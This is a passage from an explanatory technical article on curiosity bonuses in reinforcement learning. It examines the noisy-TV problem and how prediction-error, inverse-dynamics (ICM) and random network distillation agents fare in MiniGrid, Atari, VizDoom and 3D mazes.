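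The last case covers slips and other faults in carrying out an action. In Atari games, researchers imitate them with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. This case doesn't fit Hou and colleagues' formal definition, in which the next observation is a predictable part plus noise unrelated to the environment's dynamics. The definition fits a television well, but a slip changes where the agent is and so affects everything that follows.

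### Standard tests

The simplest test needs no agent and uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In the 2019 version by Pathak and colleagues, the model receives an image of a 0 or a 1 and has to predict the next image. A 0 is followed by another 0, and a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Some noise remains in the 0 case, because the model cannot predict how the next 0 will be drawn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues made this case fully predictable by showing the identical image of the 0 again.

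After a 1, the prediction with the lowest squared error is a blurred average of eight digits, which never matches the digit that appears. Once the model has trained, a good bonus should be equal for the two kinds of transition. Prediction error failed this test in both versions because it kept giving a larger bonus after a 1. Noisy MNIST measures only the bonus, so it doesn't show how much an agent's behaviour would suffer.

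Researchers usually test how agents behave around a noisy TV by adding a remote control, an action that triggers noise, to an existing environment. In MiniGrid, a grid world of connected rooms, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used the "done" action, which otherwise had no effect. Choosing it replaced about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for prediction error visited more states than an agent with no bonus when there was no television, but the number of states it visited fell sharply when the television was added, in both the four-room and six-room layouts.

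For Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2022) added an action that replaces the next frame with random greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The game continues underneath and receives a fixed, arbitrary action. An agent rewarded for pixel errors did about as well as a noise-subtracting version without the extra action, but far worse with it. They argue that sticky actions were not enough because their randomness doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so an agent cannot trap itself by choosing actions that produce it.

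Joseph and colleagues built five newer variants on the same principle. In two MiniGrid tasks, the "drop" action gives the floor new random colours, and in a third it recolours an orb. In a maze, a simulated four-legged robot repaints the walls whenever one dimension of its action has a large enough value. In a puzzle where a robot arm presses nine buttons, pressing the centre button recolours the arm. None of these changes helps or hinders the task. The agents received no task reward, and the researchers counted what the agents achieved or covered while exploring.

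With the distractor present, the success rate of an agent rewarded for forward-model error fell to almost zero on all three MiniGrid tasks. In the maze, the agent's coverage stayed at or near its initial level. In the button puzzle, coverage fell only moderately, likely because noise takes more steps to produce there. The arm has to move to the centre button and press it to get one new colour, while the "drop" action is available at every step.

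These extra-action tests are severe because the agent can trigger the noise anywhere with the "drop" or "done" action, whereas a television on a wall traps only an agent that finds it. MiniGrid has seven actions, so an agent that starts by acting at random will trigger the noise about once every seven steps, long before it reaches the second room. A bonus that survives these tests is probably robust to action-triggered noise, but one that fails might still work in an environment with a single television in a fixed place.

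### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues wrote in their large-scale study that they had not observed the problem in their game experiments and so built an environment to demonstrate it. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that the idea of letting the agent flip through channels came from the thought experiment.

The environment was a 3D maze of nine rooms, made with the Unity game engine. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The environment's only reward was 1, for reaching the goal. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus, agents typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random.

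The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics and random features. With long enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

The reward for reaching the goal probably explains these escapes. Suppose the one-pixel television is in the exit maze from earlier and the bonus has a weight of 0.01. Watching the television forever is then worth 0.25 in discounted reward, while leaving by an exit 20 steps away is worth about 0.83, so an agent that already knows the way out will take it. The television does its harm earlier, by taking up time in which the agent would have found the exit. With a large enough bonus weight, or no task reward, the agent would keep watching even if it knew the way out.

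The experiment shows that the trap works on real networks with camera images, which the thought experiment could not establish. But the researchers installed both the television and the button, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often agents will encounter a similar trap by accident.

### Two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

Work on random network distillation (RND) produced evidence of an accidental trap the same year. RND rewards an agent for unfamiliar observations without requiring it to predict what happens next. To compare it fairly with forward-model error, Burda and colleagues changed only what the network in their RND agent had to predict. The new version predicted random features of the next observation from the current observation and action. Both agents also received the game's score as reward, and the games used sticky actions.

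In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near a doorway, one more step may or may not take the agent into the next room, depending on whether the game repeats the previous action. The model cannot predict which will happen.

The repeats are equally likely everywhere in the game, so they can't alone explain why the bonus is larger at the doorway. Suppose the game repeats the old action with probability s, and let D be the distance between the features of the two screens that might follow. The best prediction is the probability-weighted average of the two sets of features, and its average squared error is s(1 − s)D². D is small in the middle of a room, where the two screens differ only in the position of one small figure, and large at the doorway, where they show different rooms. If s is 0.25, the error is about 0.19D² in both places,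 so if D is ten times larger at the doorway, the bonus there is a hundred times larger.

An agent can trap itself with sticky actions, despite the argument that it can't. It can't change how often the game repeats the previous action instead of the one it chose, but it can choose to stay where that makes the most difference.

The forward-model agent finished with an average score of 400, against 8,152 for RND. Plain PPO, which has no bonus, scored 2,497, so the agent did much worse with the forward-model bonus than without one. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye, where the forward-model agent scored 33 and plain PPO 105, and in Pitfall!, where both scored 0. The bonus still helped in Venture despite sticky actions, with the forward-model agent scoring 1,712 and plain PPO 0.

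The diagnosis is based on the trained agent's behavior, and it is convincing because the agent settled at exactly the point where, in theory, the prediction error cannot fall. The scores alone would be weaker evidence. A forward-model bonus had improved the average score in this game in the large-scale study, but that experiment used a different bonus weight and treated the end of a game differently, so comparing the two experiments' scores does not isolate the effect of sticky actions.

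### Reshuffled banks in Bank Heist

Bank Heist contains a trap even without sticky actions. The player drives a getaway car around four mazes, robbing banks and avoiding police cars or destroying them with dynamite. Each time the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in random places.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed the trap in published gameplay videos of an agent rewarded for forward-model error in inverse-dynamics features. The agent drove in and out of the maze endlessly while dropping dynamite. Its model could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode, so the errors stayed high. Burda and colleagues had run this type of agent and one other on 48 Atari games and reported seeing no such problem.

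The score alone would not have revealed this trap, because when the banks reappear, one occasionally lands on top of the car and earns the agent points. Mavor-Parker and colleagues therefore also measured how many pixels of the maze the car crossed in an average episode. This coverage fell sharply as the score rose. A noise-subtracting version of the same agent avoided the trap and covered more of the maze, but scored poorly.

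In the later paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues add that the trapped agent explored at first and fell into the pattern only afterwards. The toy example predicts the same order, with the corridor ahead for 14 visits and the television ahead after that. Most of the other methods they tested were relatively unaffected by the trap but did not explore the maze especially well either.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) confirms the trap with a different prediction-error agent, BYOL-Explore. The random banks and bombs derailed its progress immediately, with or without the game's own reward, and so did adding sticky actions at a 10% rate. A version modified to handle randomness did far better. However, the evidence is the game score, averaged over three runs, and the trapped agent scored badly here but well in the experiments of Mavor-Parker and colleagues.

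Both results are possible, because the points in this trap come from banks that happen to land on the car, and two agents can behave differently at the same source of noise. The disagreement makes the earlier finding, that curious agents outscored random play in about three-quarters of Atari games, weaker evidence of exploration. Some of those points may have come from agents that had stopped exploring, and some of the low scores from agents that were exploring well. Burda and colleagues had called the score just a proxy for exploration, and without a measure of coverage for each game, there is no way to tell how many of the 48 games contained a similar trap.

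## Inverse-dynamics features: predicting only what the agent can affect

The agent that drove endlessly in and out of the mazes in Bank Heist was predicting features designed to leave out noise. These features come from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017. They knew of Schmidhuber's suggestion to reward improvement in prediction instead of error, but wrote that there was no computationally feasible way to measure it. So they kept prediction error as the bonus and tried to remove unpredictable things from what the agent predicts.

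### Three networks and one loss

The module has three neural networks, which train together while the agent explores. The agent's input at time t, sₜ, is a stack of the latest four frames, each in greyscale at 42 by 42 pixels.

1. The encoder turns sₜ into 288 features, φ(sₜ).
2. The inverse model takes φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and gives a probability for each action the agent might have taken between them. Its loss, L_I, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual action.
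3. The forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ and outputs a prediction, φ̂(sₜ₊₁), of the next features. Its loss is L_F = ½‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

The bonus is the forward model's squared error times a scaling factor η:

iₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

With four actions, an inverse model that gives each action equal probability has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives the right action a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11. The encoder trains with the inverse model, so it learns to output whatever helps identify the action.

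Pathak and colleagues combine everything into one quantity to minimise:

−λ E[Σ rₜ] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F

The first term is the policy's expected total reward, with a minus sign because training minimises the sum. λ is 0.1 and β is 0.2, and this value of β gives the inverse loss four times the weight of the forward loss. The policy update treats each bonus as a fixed number, so nothing trains the forward model to make larger errors.

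ICM needs both prediction losses. The forward loss alone would be zero if the encoder gave every image the same features, but the inverse model could then only guess the action. The inverse loss alone doesn't penalise features that carry noise alongside the useful information. A randomly initialised encoder lets some noise through, and only the forward loss directly penalises it. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) describes ICM as training its encoder on the inverse loss only, but in the 2017 paper's formula the forward loss trains it too.

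### Cars, leaves and the agent itself

Pathak and colleagues divide everything that can change an observation into three kinds:

- things the agent controls
- things it can't control but that affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver
- things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as leaves moving in a breeze

They want features that include the first two and exclude the third. They argue that the leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so their positions don't help the inverse model, and training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. If the features exclude the leaves, the forward model never has to predict them and the agent gets no bonus for watching them.

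Ivashkov and colleagues tested this in a simple world whose observations are pictures of coloured dots. They trained an encoder on both losses, using recorded data instead of a curious agent. In one version, the actions move one dot while a second dot moves at random. The encoder's 64 output features varied along only two independent directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. In a harder version with six controllable coordinates and a random dot, the features varied along six directions. Encoding the random dot would have raised the forward loss, because its position is unpredictable, without lowering the inverse loss. This is good evidence that the two losses together can remove passive noise, at least from simple images.

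The same argument also excludes the second kind of thing, which can affect the agent but is outside its control. An oncoming car's position is no more useful than a leaf's for inferring which way the agent steered. If the features leave out the car, the agent gets no reward for discovering how cars behave, even though a car can end its journey. Burda and colleagues accordingly rated inverse-dynamics features as only "maybe" sufficient. Pathak and colleagues say they want the features to include such things, but the loss has no term for them.

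The car can get back into the features if the agent reacts to it. If the agent brakes whenever a car approaches, the inverse model can use the car to predict braking. But irrelevant things can get in the same way. If the agent also drives more slowly at dusk, the colour of the sky helps predict its actions too. Ivashkov and colleagues list among the limitations of their method that the policy can make the agent's actions correlate with something the agent doesn't control.

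Inverse-dynamics features can also omit things the agent does control. Suppose a corridor has 30 numbered cells, each with a different appearance, and the agent can step left, step right or stay. Let the only feature be the remainder when the cell number is divided by 3. A step right raises the remainder by one (with 2 going back to 0), a step left lowers it by one, and staying leaves it unchanged, so the inverse model can identify every action. The forward model also predicts perfectly once it has learned the pattern from the first few cells, so the agent gets no bonus for reaching the others. Both losses are then zero, so further training won't improve the features.

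Ivashkov and colleagues cite several published counterexamples of this sort, in which a model that looks only one step ahead can't distinguish two states. Inverse models that compare observations several steps apart can avoid the problem, but the proofs assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent's actions have deterministic results, and that the noise doesn't depend on those actions. In practice, an encoder probably keeps more information than it needs, since even an untrained random network preserves enough of an Atari screen to be useful.

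### Results in Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it finds a vest within 2,100 steps. They trained the agent with A3C, a standard learning algorithm at the time, and compared A3C alone, A3C with ICM, and A3C with a bonus for errors in predicting pixels. They also varied the distance from the start to the vest.

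| Setting | Start | A3C alone | Pixel prediction | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Any of 17 places, some near the vest | Learns slowly | Learns, but less well than ICM | Learns fastest |
| Sparse | A room 270 steps away | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Very sparse | A room 350 steps away | Fails | Fails | Perfect score in 66% of runs |

They ran each algorithm three times, so 66% presumably means two runs out of three. The very sparse result is therefore encouraging, but three runs are too few to show how reliable the method is. In the sparse setting, they also replaced the bonus with random numbers drawn from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the vest. This makes it unlikely that ICM helped merely by adding randomness to the agent's behaviour.

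To test the argument about noise, they replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the sparse setting. ICM still scored perfectly, while the pixel-predicting agent, which had succeeded without the noise, did much worse. This shows that inverse-dynamics features can work despite a lot of passive noise. However, the noise filled the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so it couldn't draw the agent to a particular place as a noisy TV can.

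In Super Mario Bros., the agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies, all without any reward from the game. A pit 38% of the way through stopped it. Jumping the pit takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and the agent got no bonus for coming close.

The third level produced the opposite of the noisy-TV problem. An agent trained on the first level travelled an average distance of 319 on the third without further training. After more training there, with curiosity as the only reward, the average fell to 97.5. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't get past a hard section and could already predict everything before it, so the bonus fell almost to zero and the policy then slowly deteriorated. Removing unpredictable things from the features does not help with this problem, and removing too much could make it worse.

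### Why a remote control defeats the features

Suppose the agent stands in front of a television with three channels. It can do nothing or press a button that switches at random to one of the other two channels. If the encoder gives all three channels the same features, the inverse model can't distinguish pressing the button from doing nothing. If the encoder gives only channels 1 and 2 the same features, the inverse model misses every switch between those two. The inverse model can recognise every press only if the features differ for all three channels.

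The forward model can then use the agent's button press to predict that the channel will change, but not which channel will appear. Suppose the three channels have the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). From channel 1, the best prediction is (0, ½, ½), and the squared error is ½ whichever channel comes next. The agent therefore earns a bonus of η/4 for every press, however long it trains, and no bonus for leaving the television alone.

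The features don't have to contain the whole picture. If each press brings up a new photograph, its average brightness will nearly always differ from the last one's, so brightness alone is enough to detect the press. But the next photograph's brightness is random too. A wall of static, by contrast, changes whether or not the agent acts, so none of its features help identify the action.

The argument has two gaps. First, the features must differ between channels, but by no fixed amount. Training could shrink the differences, and the bonus with them, as long as the inverse model can still detect them. Second, ICM's encoder receives four frames at once, so it could compare the latest two and output a single feature meaning "the picture has just changed". That feature would identify the press and be perfectly predictable from the action. Both solutions reduce the forward loss, so whether a real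 network's features still encode the television's random content depends on the solution training reaches.

The evidence so far suggests that the noisy-TV problem usually survives the switch to inverse-dynamics features when the agent can control the noise. In the Unity maze, a television whose channel the agent could change drastically slowed learning for an agent using these features. Pathak and colleagues themselves wrote in their 2019 paper on disagreement that the features can handle noisy observations but fail when the agent is the source of the noise.

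Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, where the agent observes a car's position and velocity. They added an action that freezes the car and replaces both numbers with random ones. Without this action, an agent using inverse-dynamics features visited 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and velocity, counted in 100 bins. With it, coverage fell to 12.8%, the largest drop among the seven methods they tested. This test is especially hard on inverse-dynamics features because the noise appears in the same two numbers that the encoder needs to recognise ordinary actions, so it can't discard them.

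The same reasoning applies when the agent's own movements have random results, as with sticky actions. The encoder must represent the agent's position to identify its steps, so the features also show when a step fails. Inverse-dynamics features therefore don't protect against this randomness at the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found a similar trap by accident. They wrote their own version of ICM, confirmed that it matched the published VizDoom results, and then ran it in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator that generates a new maze for each episode. The standard controls include firing a weapon, and in mazes where the goal was hard to reach, the ICM agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, much as it would keep changing channels on a noisy TV if it had the remote control. The inverse model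 has to recognise firing, so the features have to register its visible effects. Savinov and colleagues don't establish whether those effects were random or just hard for the model to predict.

Firing explained only part of ICM's poor exploration. With no task reward, the ICM agent scored 72 on a measure of maze coverage, compared with 191 for an agent with no bonus. When Savinov and colleagues removed the firing button, the ICM agent scored 87 and the agent with no bonus scored 217. Judging from videos, they suspected that the ICM agent now stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most. Each score is an average over 30 runs, so this is stronger evidence than the original three-run experiments, and it shows that ICM can reduce exploration even in an environment not designed to defeat it.

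### Controllable features in 2026

Researchers have recently returned to limiting features to what an agent can control, mainly to help robots ignore moving backgrounds. Three systems from 2026 handle passive distractors well, but none solves the problem of action-triggered noise, because each treats a distractor as something that actions can't change. They also use the features for planning or for learning a task, so their results don't directly show how a curiosity bonus would behave.

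Ivashkov and colleagues' system is the closest to ICM. It uses the same two losses but plans with the forward model instead of rewarding the agent for that model's errors. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system without an inverse model. If pressing a button changed a picture at random, the two losses would conflict as they do in ICM, because the inverse loss would favour features that reveal the press while the forward loss would penalise features the forward model can't predict.

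*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the features into two groups. An inverse model has to recover the action from the first group, and a loss penalises the second group if it reveals the action. Each group has its own forward model, but only the first group's receives the action. The agent plans with the first group only. Byrd and colleagues tested the system with coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the image. In Reacher, where a thin two-jointed arm has to reach a target, it succeeded in 48% of trials with two rectangles, against 10% for the system of Ivashkov and colleagues. Without rectangles it did slightly worse, at 61% against 66%.

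If the agent has a remote control, this division would probably put the television in the controllable group, which is the wrong one. The picture shows whether the agent pressed the button, so the inverse loss would favour keeping it in that group and the further loss would push it out of the uncontrollable group. Byrd and colleagues also assume that uncontrollable things never affect controllable ones, and they say their method doesn't cover cases such as a person working beside a robot. That person belongs to the second of the three kinds in the 2017 paper, so the method also leaves the problem of the oncoming car unsolved.

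Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) point out in *Discovering What You Can Control* that if a hidden cause influences both the agent's actions and some irrelevant signal, the signal can carry more information about the actions than the agent's true state does. To filter out such signals, their method has the agent act for 80 episodes under a simple fixed policy and then for another 80 with completely random actions. Random actions break any link with a hidden cause, so the method keeps only those parts of the observation whose typical changes differ between the two sets of episodes. In the hardest version of a simulated running task, an agent that used only the selected signals scored 436, compared with 63 for an agent that received every signal and 472 for one that was told which signals mattered.

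This method would exclude the colour of the sky at dusk, which doesn't depend on how the agent drives, but it would not exclude the television. If the agent presses the button more often in one set of episodes than in the other, the picture also changes more often in that set, so the method will correctly classify the picture as something the agent can affect.

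## Random network distillation: rewarding unfamiliar observations

Unlike the inverse-dynamics approach, which changes what the forward model has to predict, random network distillation (RND) uses no forward model. After each step, the agent passes its new observation through two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to imitate the first. The bonus is the second network's error. Burda and colleagues argued in 2018 that RND avoids the noisy-TV problem because the first network always gives the same output for a given image. RND does avoid some forms of the problem, including the doorway that trapped their forward-model agent, but in later experiments an endless supply of new random images still trapped RND agents.

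### A fixed network and its imitator

The fixed network, f, is the target, and the learning network, f̂, is the predictor. Each turns an image into a list of numbers. The target's numbers have no particular meaning, since nobody trains it. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists for the new observation:

iₜ = ‖f̂(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Suppose the target gives (0.7, −0.2) for the first view of a new room and the predictor gives (0.1, 0.6). The bonus is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Training moves the predictor towards (0.7, −0.2), so the bonus for the same view is smaller next time.

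The target never trains, so it can't adapt to the scale of its input. If the pixels barely vary, its output barely varies either and carries little information about the image. Burda and colleagues therefore whiten each image first by subtracting each pixel's running average and dividing by its running standard deviation, then clip the result to between −5 and 5. For a pixel with an average brightness of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a brightness of 0.26 becomes 3, while 0.80 would become 30 and is clipped to 5. A small change in a usually constant part of the screen can therefore have a large effect. The initial averages and deviations come from an agent that acts at random for a short time before training starts.

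The two networks receive only the latest frame, while the policy receives the last four. RND therefore can't distinguish two moments that differ only in the direction an enemy is moving.

When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on a random quarter of the experience so that the bonus would fade at the same rate as before. Training on all of it would have made the predictor learn faster, leaving the policy less time to explore beyond each newly rewarded place before the bonus faded.

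### Two returns with different rules

The RND agent also adds up its two rewards differently. Its extrinsic return stops when a game ends, but its intrinsic return continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues compare the agent to a person attempting a difficult jump towards a secret room. If she fails, she has to replay the dull start of the game, but she can still discover everything she could have discovered before. An agent whose intrinsic return stopped at "game over" would ignore those later discoveries and might never try the jump. The extrinsic return has to stop when a game ends because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

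The value network therefore has two outputs, or heads, one for each return, and the agent adds them. Separate heads also allow separate discount factors. The main experiments used 0.999 for the game's reward and 0.99 for the bonus. At 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while at 0.99 it keeps 0.7%.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents found more rooms when the intrinsic return continued past the end of the game, but when they also received the game's reward, the average score was about the same either way. Using two heads didn't help when both returns stopped at "game over". Raising the discount factor for the game's reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus's discount factor as well made the score worse.

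### Why the error measures novelty

Burda and colleagues tested the idea without an agent, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images. The zeros stood for places an agent has visited many times, and the other digit for places it has rarely visited. The predictor's error on new examples of the other digit was smaller when the training set contained more examples of that digit.

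RND depends on the predictor's limited ability to generalise. If the predictor matched the target on every image, the agent would get no bonus, even in rooms it had never entered. Such a predictor exists, since the target itself is one, but ordinary training did not find it in this test. Learning to match the target on zeros was not enough to match it on other digits.

A second justification comes from a method for estimating uncertainty that Ian Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018. The method trains an ensemble, or group, of models on the same data. Each model is the sum of a fixed random function, called its prior, and a trainable function, and training fits the sum to the data. The models make similar predictions where data is plentiful, but their predictions differ elsewhere because their priors are different.

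Now suppose the right answer is always zero. Each trainable function then has to cancel its random prior by imitating it with the sign reversed. Apart from the sign, this is what the RND predictor does. Each number in its output acts as one member of an ensemble, and the average squared error estimates the variance among them. Burda and colleagues note that this assumes an unbiased ensemble, and the members here share many of their weights. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the methods are equivalent.

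This uncertainty is about an arbitrary function of the image. A low error means that the agent has seen similar images, not that it can predict what will happen there.

### The 2018 results

RND was the first method to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues reported these average scores at the end of training:

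| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In one long run, an agent visited all 24, finished the level once and scored 17,500. Even agents that received no game reward consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. The bonus also made a large difference in Venture and Private Eye, but little or none in Solaris. In Pitfall!, neither the agent with the bonus nor the one without it found any positive reward.

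Most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames of experience, which is over a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second. When Burda and colleagues reran their best setting on Montezuma's Revenge with ten new random seeds, the average differed greatly from that of the first five. They think this is probably because so much depends on single choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right.

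The agent rarely finished the first level because it usually spent its keys too early. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens any door but works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent saved enough keys only occasionally, by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not decisions that have to be coordinated over a long time. The discount factor probably adds to the difficulty, since at 0.99 the bonus for reaching a new room hundreds of steps away is discounted to almost nothing.

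### What has surpassed it

Never Give Up, which a DeepMind group published a year or so later, uses RND as one of two parts. As Yuan describes it, the other part is a memory that the agent empties at the start of each episode. This gives a high bonus for an observation with few close neighbours in the memory. RND then supplies a multiplier:

iₜ = episodic bonus × min(max(αₜ, 1), L)

The factor αₜ is large when the observation is new compared with everything the agent has ever seen, and L is its upper limit. Once nothing is new in that sense, the multiplier is 1 and the episodic bonus remains, so the agent keeps exploring in every game. Yuan says Never Give Up was the first method to get a positive score in Pitfall! without privileged information.

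In 2020, its successor, Agent57, became the first agent to beat the average human score in all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore, which stores the places an agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It scored several times as much as RND in Montezuma's Revenge, but its best-known version returns to a place by restoring a saved state of the game, which a physical robot can't do.

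With less training, RND can score higher than Never Give Up. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) trained several methods for 50 million frames each on six hard Atari games. On a scale where 100 is human performance, RND averaged 51 and Never Give Up averaged 31.

### Do bonuses help across Atari?

Researchers often tune a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then report results for a few similar games. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) checked whether the benefits carry over to other games in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added RND, ICM and two pseudo-count bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions. For comparison, they used ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes a random one. They tuned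 the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, then tested them on the other hard-exploration games and on a group of mostly easy ones.

The bonuses helped in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents using ε-greedy exploration did badly there, while an older pseudo-count method reached about 5,000 points and the other bonus methods consistently reached 2,500. In the other hard games, the bonuses did not differ visibly from ε-greedy, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did clearly better. In the mostly easy group, the pseudo-count method did worse than ε-greedy in every game but Seaquest. RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy, so the study's general warning that bonuses hurt in easy games applies mainly to pseudo-counts.

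Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that some of the progress credited to bonuses came from better learning algorithms. The 2018 results for Gravitar support this, since PPO without a bonus beat the best earlier method by more than 1,200 points.

The study is good evidence that adding an RND bonus to an existing agent often won't help, but weaker evidence about what the full method can do with more training. It left out the 2018 paper's other techniques, which had been important to the final score, and it trained agents on about a tenth as many frames. It also covered only about ten games.

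Results outside Atari are also uneven. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested eight exploration methods on simulated robots. Each agent first explored without any task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. ICM, which is older than RND, gave the best results when the agents worked from camera images. In half of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer either didn't improve later learning or made it worse.

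*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested two newer bonuses, E3B and NovelD, on tasks that require memory. In one task, agents succeeded consistently only with a bonus. In another, NovelD cut the training one agent needed from 12.6 million steps to 0.7 million. In a third, neither bonus had any effect. A policy with no memory also gained little, because it couldn't remember the cue after finding it.

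### Does a fixed target remove the noisy-TV problem?

Burda and colleagues wrote that RND "obviates" two of their four causes of prediction error, randomness and a model too limited for the problem, because the designer can choose a target that is deterministic and that the predictor can represent.

This holds for images the agent sees repeatedly. The one-pixel television has only two frames, so the predictor soon matches the target on both and the bonus falls towards zero, whereas a forward model's squared error stays at 0.25. The same applies to the three-channel television and to the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent already knows both rooms.

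But a television can also produce a permanent lack of data, the one cause of error that RND is meant to reward. A screen of 10 black-or-white pixels has 1,024 possible frames, while a screen of 100 has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At 60 random frames a second, the larger screen would have shown fewer than 10²⁰ frames since the Big Bang. Almost every frame is a new input, so RND can keep rewarding the agent for watching.

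However many frames there are, the predictor may not need to train on them all. If the target were a weighted sum of the 100 pixels, the predictor could work out every weight from about 100 frames, and its error would then be zero on all the others. A real target is a deep network, which is a much more complicated function to learn. The predictor could still learn it in principle, so the bonus for static has no noise floor in the strict sense. In practice, the error may fall too slowly to stop the agent from watching the static.

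RND's limited generalisation makes it vulnerable to new noise, but faster generalisation might not be a solution either. A predictor that could match the target on all static after a small sample might also match it on rooms the agent has never entered, and the bonus would then not lead the agent there.

Bhaskara and Wang ran the clearest experiment, in a grid world where half the cells show 200 new random pixels at every visit. They tested one version of RND that received the agent's row and column and another that received the pixels. The measure is again the model's average error on the learnable half, so lower is better.

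| Exploration method | Final error |
|---|---|
| RND on position | 2.22 |
| Random walk | 2.35 |
| RND on pixels | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

RND was trapped almost as badly as plain prediction error when its input was pixels. It wasn't trapped when its input was position, because there are only 900 cells and each soon becomes familiar. The comparison is convincing because only the input differs. Even so, RND on position did not clearly beat random walking, given the variation across five runs. It spent 53% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half because its bonus, like one based on visit counts, is no higher for cells where there is something to learn.

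Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, using their extra action that replaces the next frame with random photographs. RND did better than agents rewarded for pixel errors when the action was absent, but unlike their noise-subtracting agent, it was vulnerable when the action was present. They concluded that RND can escape some random traps but remains vulnerable to those with many novel states. Their photographs came from a collection of 60,000, so a trap does not need infinitely many images.

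Le and colleagues tested RND in a 3D maze where the agent could choose at any time to watch a television showing white noise. The noise earned a higher bonus than either the walls or the red box the agent was supposed to find. RND did worse than PPO without a bonus. Laskin and colleagues also write that RND can suffer from the noisy-TV problem, but they didn't test this.

Together, the three experiments refute the claim that random network distillation is generally immune to the noisy-TV problem. They don't show how often the problem would arise by accident, because in two of them the agent could always reach the noise with one action, and in the third the noise filled half the world.

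In the other hard cases, RND's bonus should depend on whether the images become familiar. It should fade for a slipping wheel or for another robot crossing a familiar floor, even if the agent never learns to predict either. A bunch of keys is harder to judge because it rarely lands in exactly the same position twice, but the predictor may generalise from one tangle to another.

### Remembering what is close by

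Savinov and colleagues proposed a bonus based on how many steps it takes to reach an observation. Changing the channel may bring up an unexpected picture, but that picture is only one step from the last one, so an agent that can recognise this has no reason to count the picture as new.

Savinov and colleagues' method, episodic curiosity, trains a network to estimate the probability that one observation is reachable from another within k steps. It trains on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience. Pairs at most k steps apart are positive examples, and pairs much further apart are negative examples. Savinov and colleagues leave out the pairs in between to make the two groups easier to separate.

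While exploring, the agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode and calculates its bonus as follows.

1. The network compares the new observation with every observation in the memory and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1.
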